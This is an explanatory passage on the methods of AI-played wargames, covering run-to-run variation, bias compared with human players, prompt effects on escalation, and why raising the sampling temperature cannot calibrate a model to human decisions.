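Running one model more times doesn't show how far it differs from people. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it in the magazine War on the Rocks. Weighing a steak 100 times on that scale gives a precise but wrong weight. Running a model 1,000 times likewise gives a precise measurement of that model, but you can detect its bias only by comparing it with something else.

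With 1,000 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but two models from the same company can differ by far more. In the conference version of the experts' study, GPT-3.5 called up reserves or introduced a draft 52 percentage points more often than GPT-4. More runs would have made both rates more precise but would not have shown which was closer to human behaviour.

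A model's results sometimes hardly vary between runs. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. They suspect that the model was reproducing the historical record instead of reasoning about the situation. If so, France always invaded because the invasion appears often in the training text, and the repeated result is not evidence that it was inevitable.

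The game's instructions can also matter more than chance. League and Dawson's simulated border dispute turned nuclear only when they told one side to resolve it on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to separate the effect of assigned goals from the effect of choosing moves from a menu. A few hundred is a realistic number for detecting a large effect, since 62 runs of each of the four combinations would total 248.

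League and Dawson nevertheless make a strong case for simulations with AI players. Human players also have biases, and organisers can't fully control their backgrounds or fatigue. Repeating a human game dozens of times takes months, while AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours and leave a much fuller record. Researchers can change one instruction, hold everything else constant, and compare models from several companies. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be judged against human players rather than perfection.

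The case for treating variation between runs as real uncertainty is strongest when the AI system itself is the subject. If a government uses a language model for advice in crises, researchers need to know the range of advice that model gives. Repeated runs measure this directly, provided the prompts and settings match those the government uses. To test whether AI players predict what people would do, League and Dawson suggest comparing them with historical decisions, human players and mathematically optimal strategies. The last comparison tests how well a model plays rather than how well it predicts people, since leaders don't always choose the best move.

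### Why no temperature is a calibration

Raising the temperature can make a model's answers as varied as people's, but it can't correct a model that gives the wrong action the highest probability, because it never changes the ranking of the options. Suppose human teams in Norland's position negotiate 30% of the time, blockade 60% and strike 10%. With the scores from the earlier example, a temperature of about 1.07 matches the human rate of strikes, but the rate of negotiation is 65% and the rate of blockades only 25%.

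Temperature also affects each token separately, while many differences between people last a whole game. Raising the temperature makes the same simulated team less predictable from one turn to the next, but it does not make half the teams consistently hawkish and the other half consistently dovish.

A setting that happened to match human choices in a crisis over Taiwan might not match them in a border dispute, with a reworded prompt or after the company updated the model. Calibration requires human results from the same kind of game, including some that the researcher sets aside to check the chosen settings. Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams would allow 24 for choosing the settings and 24 for checking them. For an action that half of all teams choose, an estimate from 24 teams would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way.
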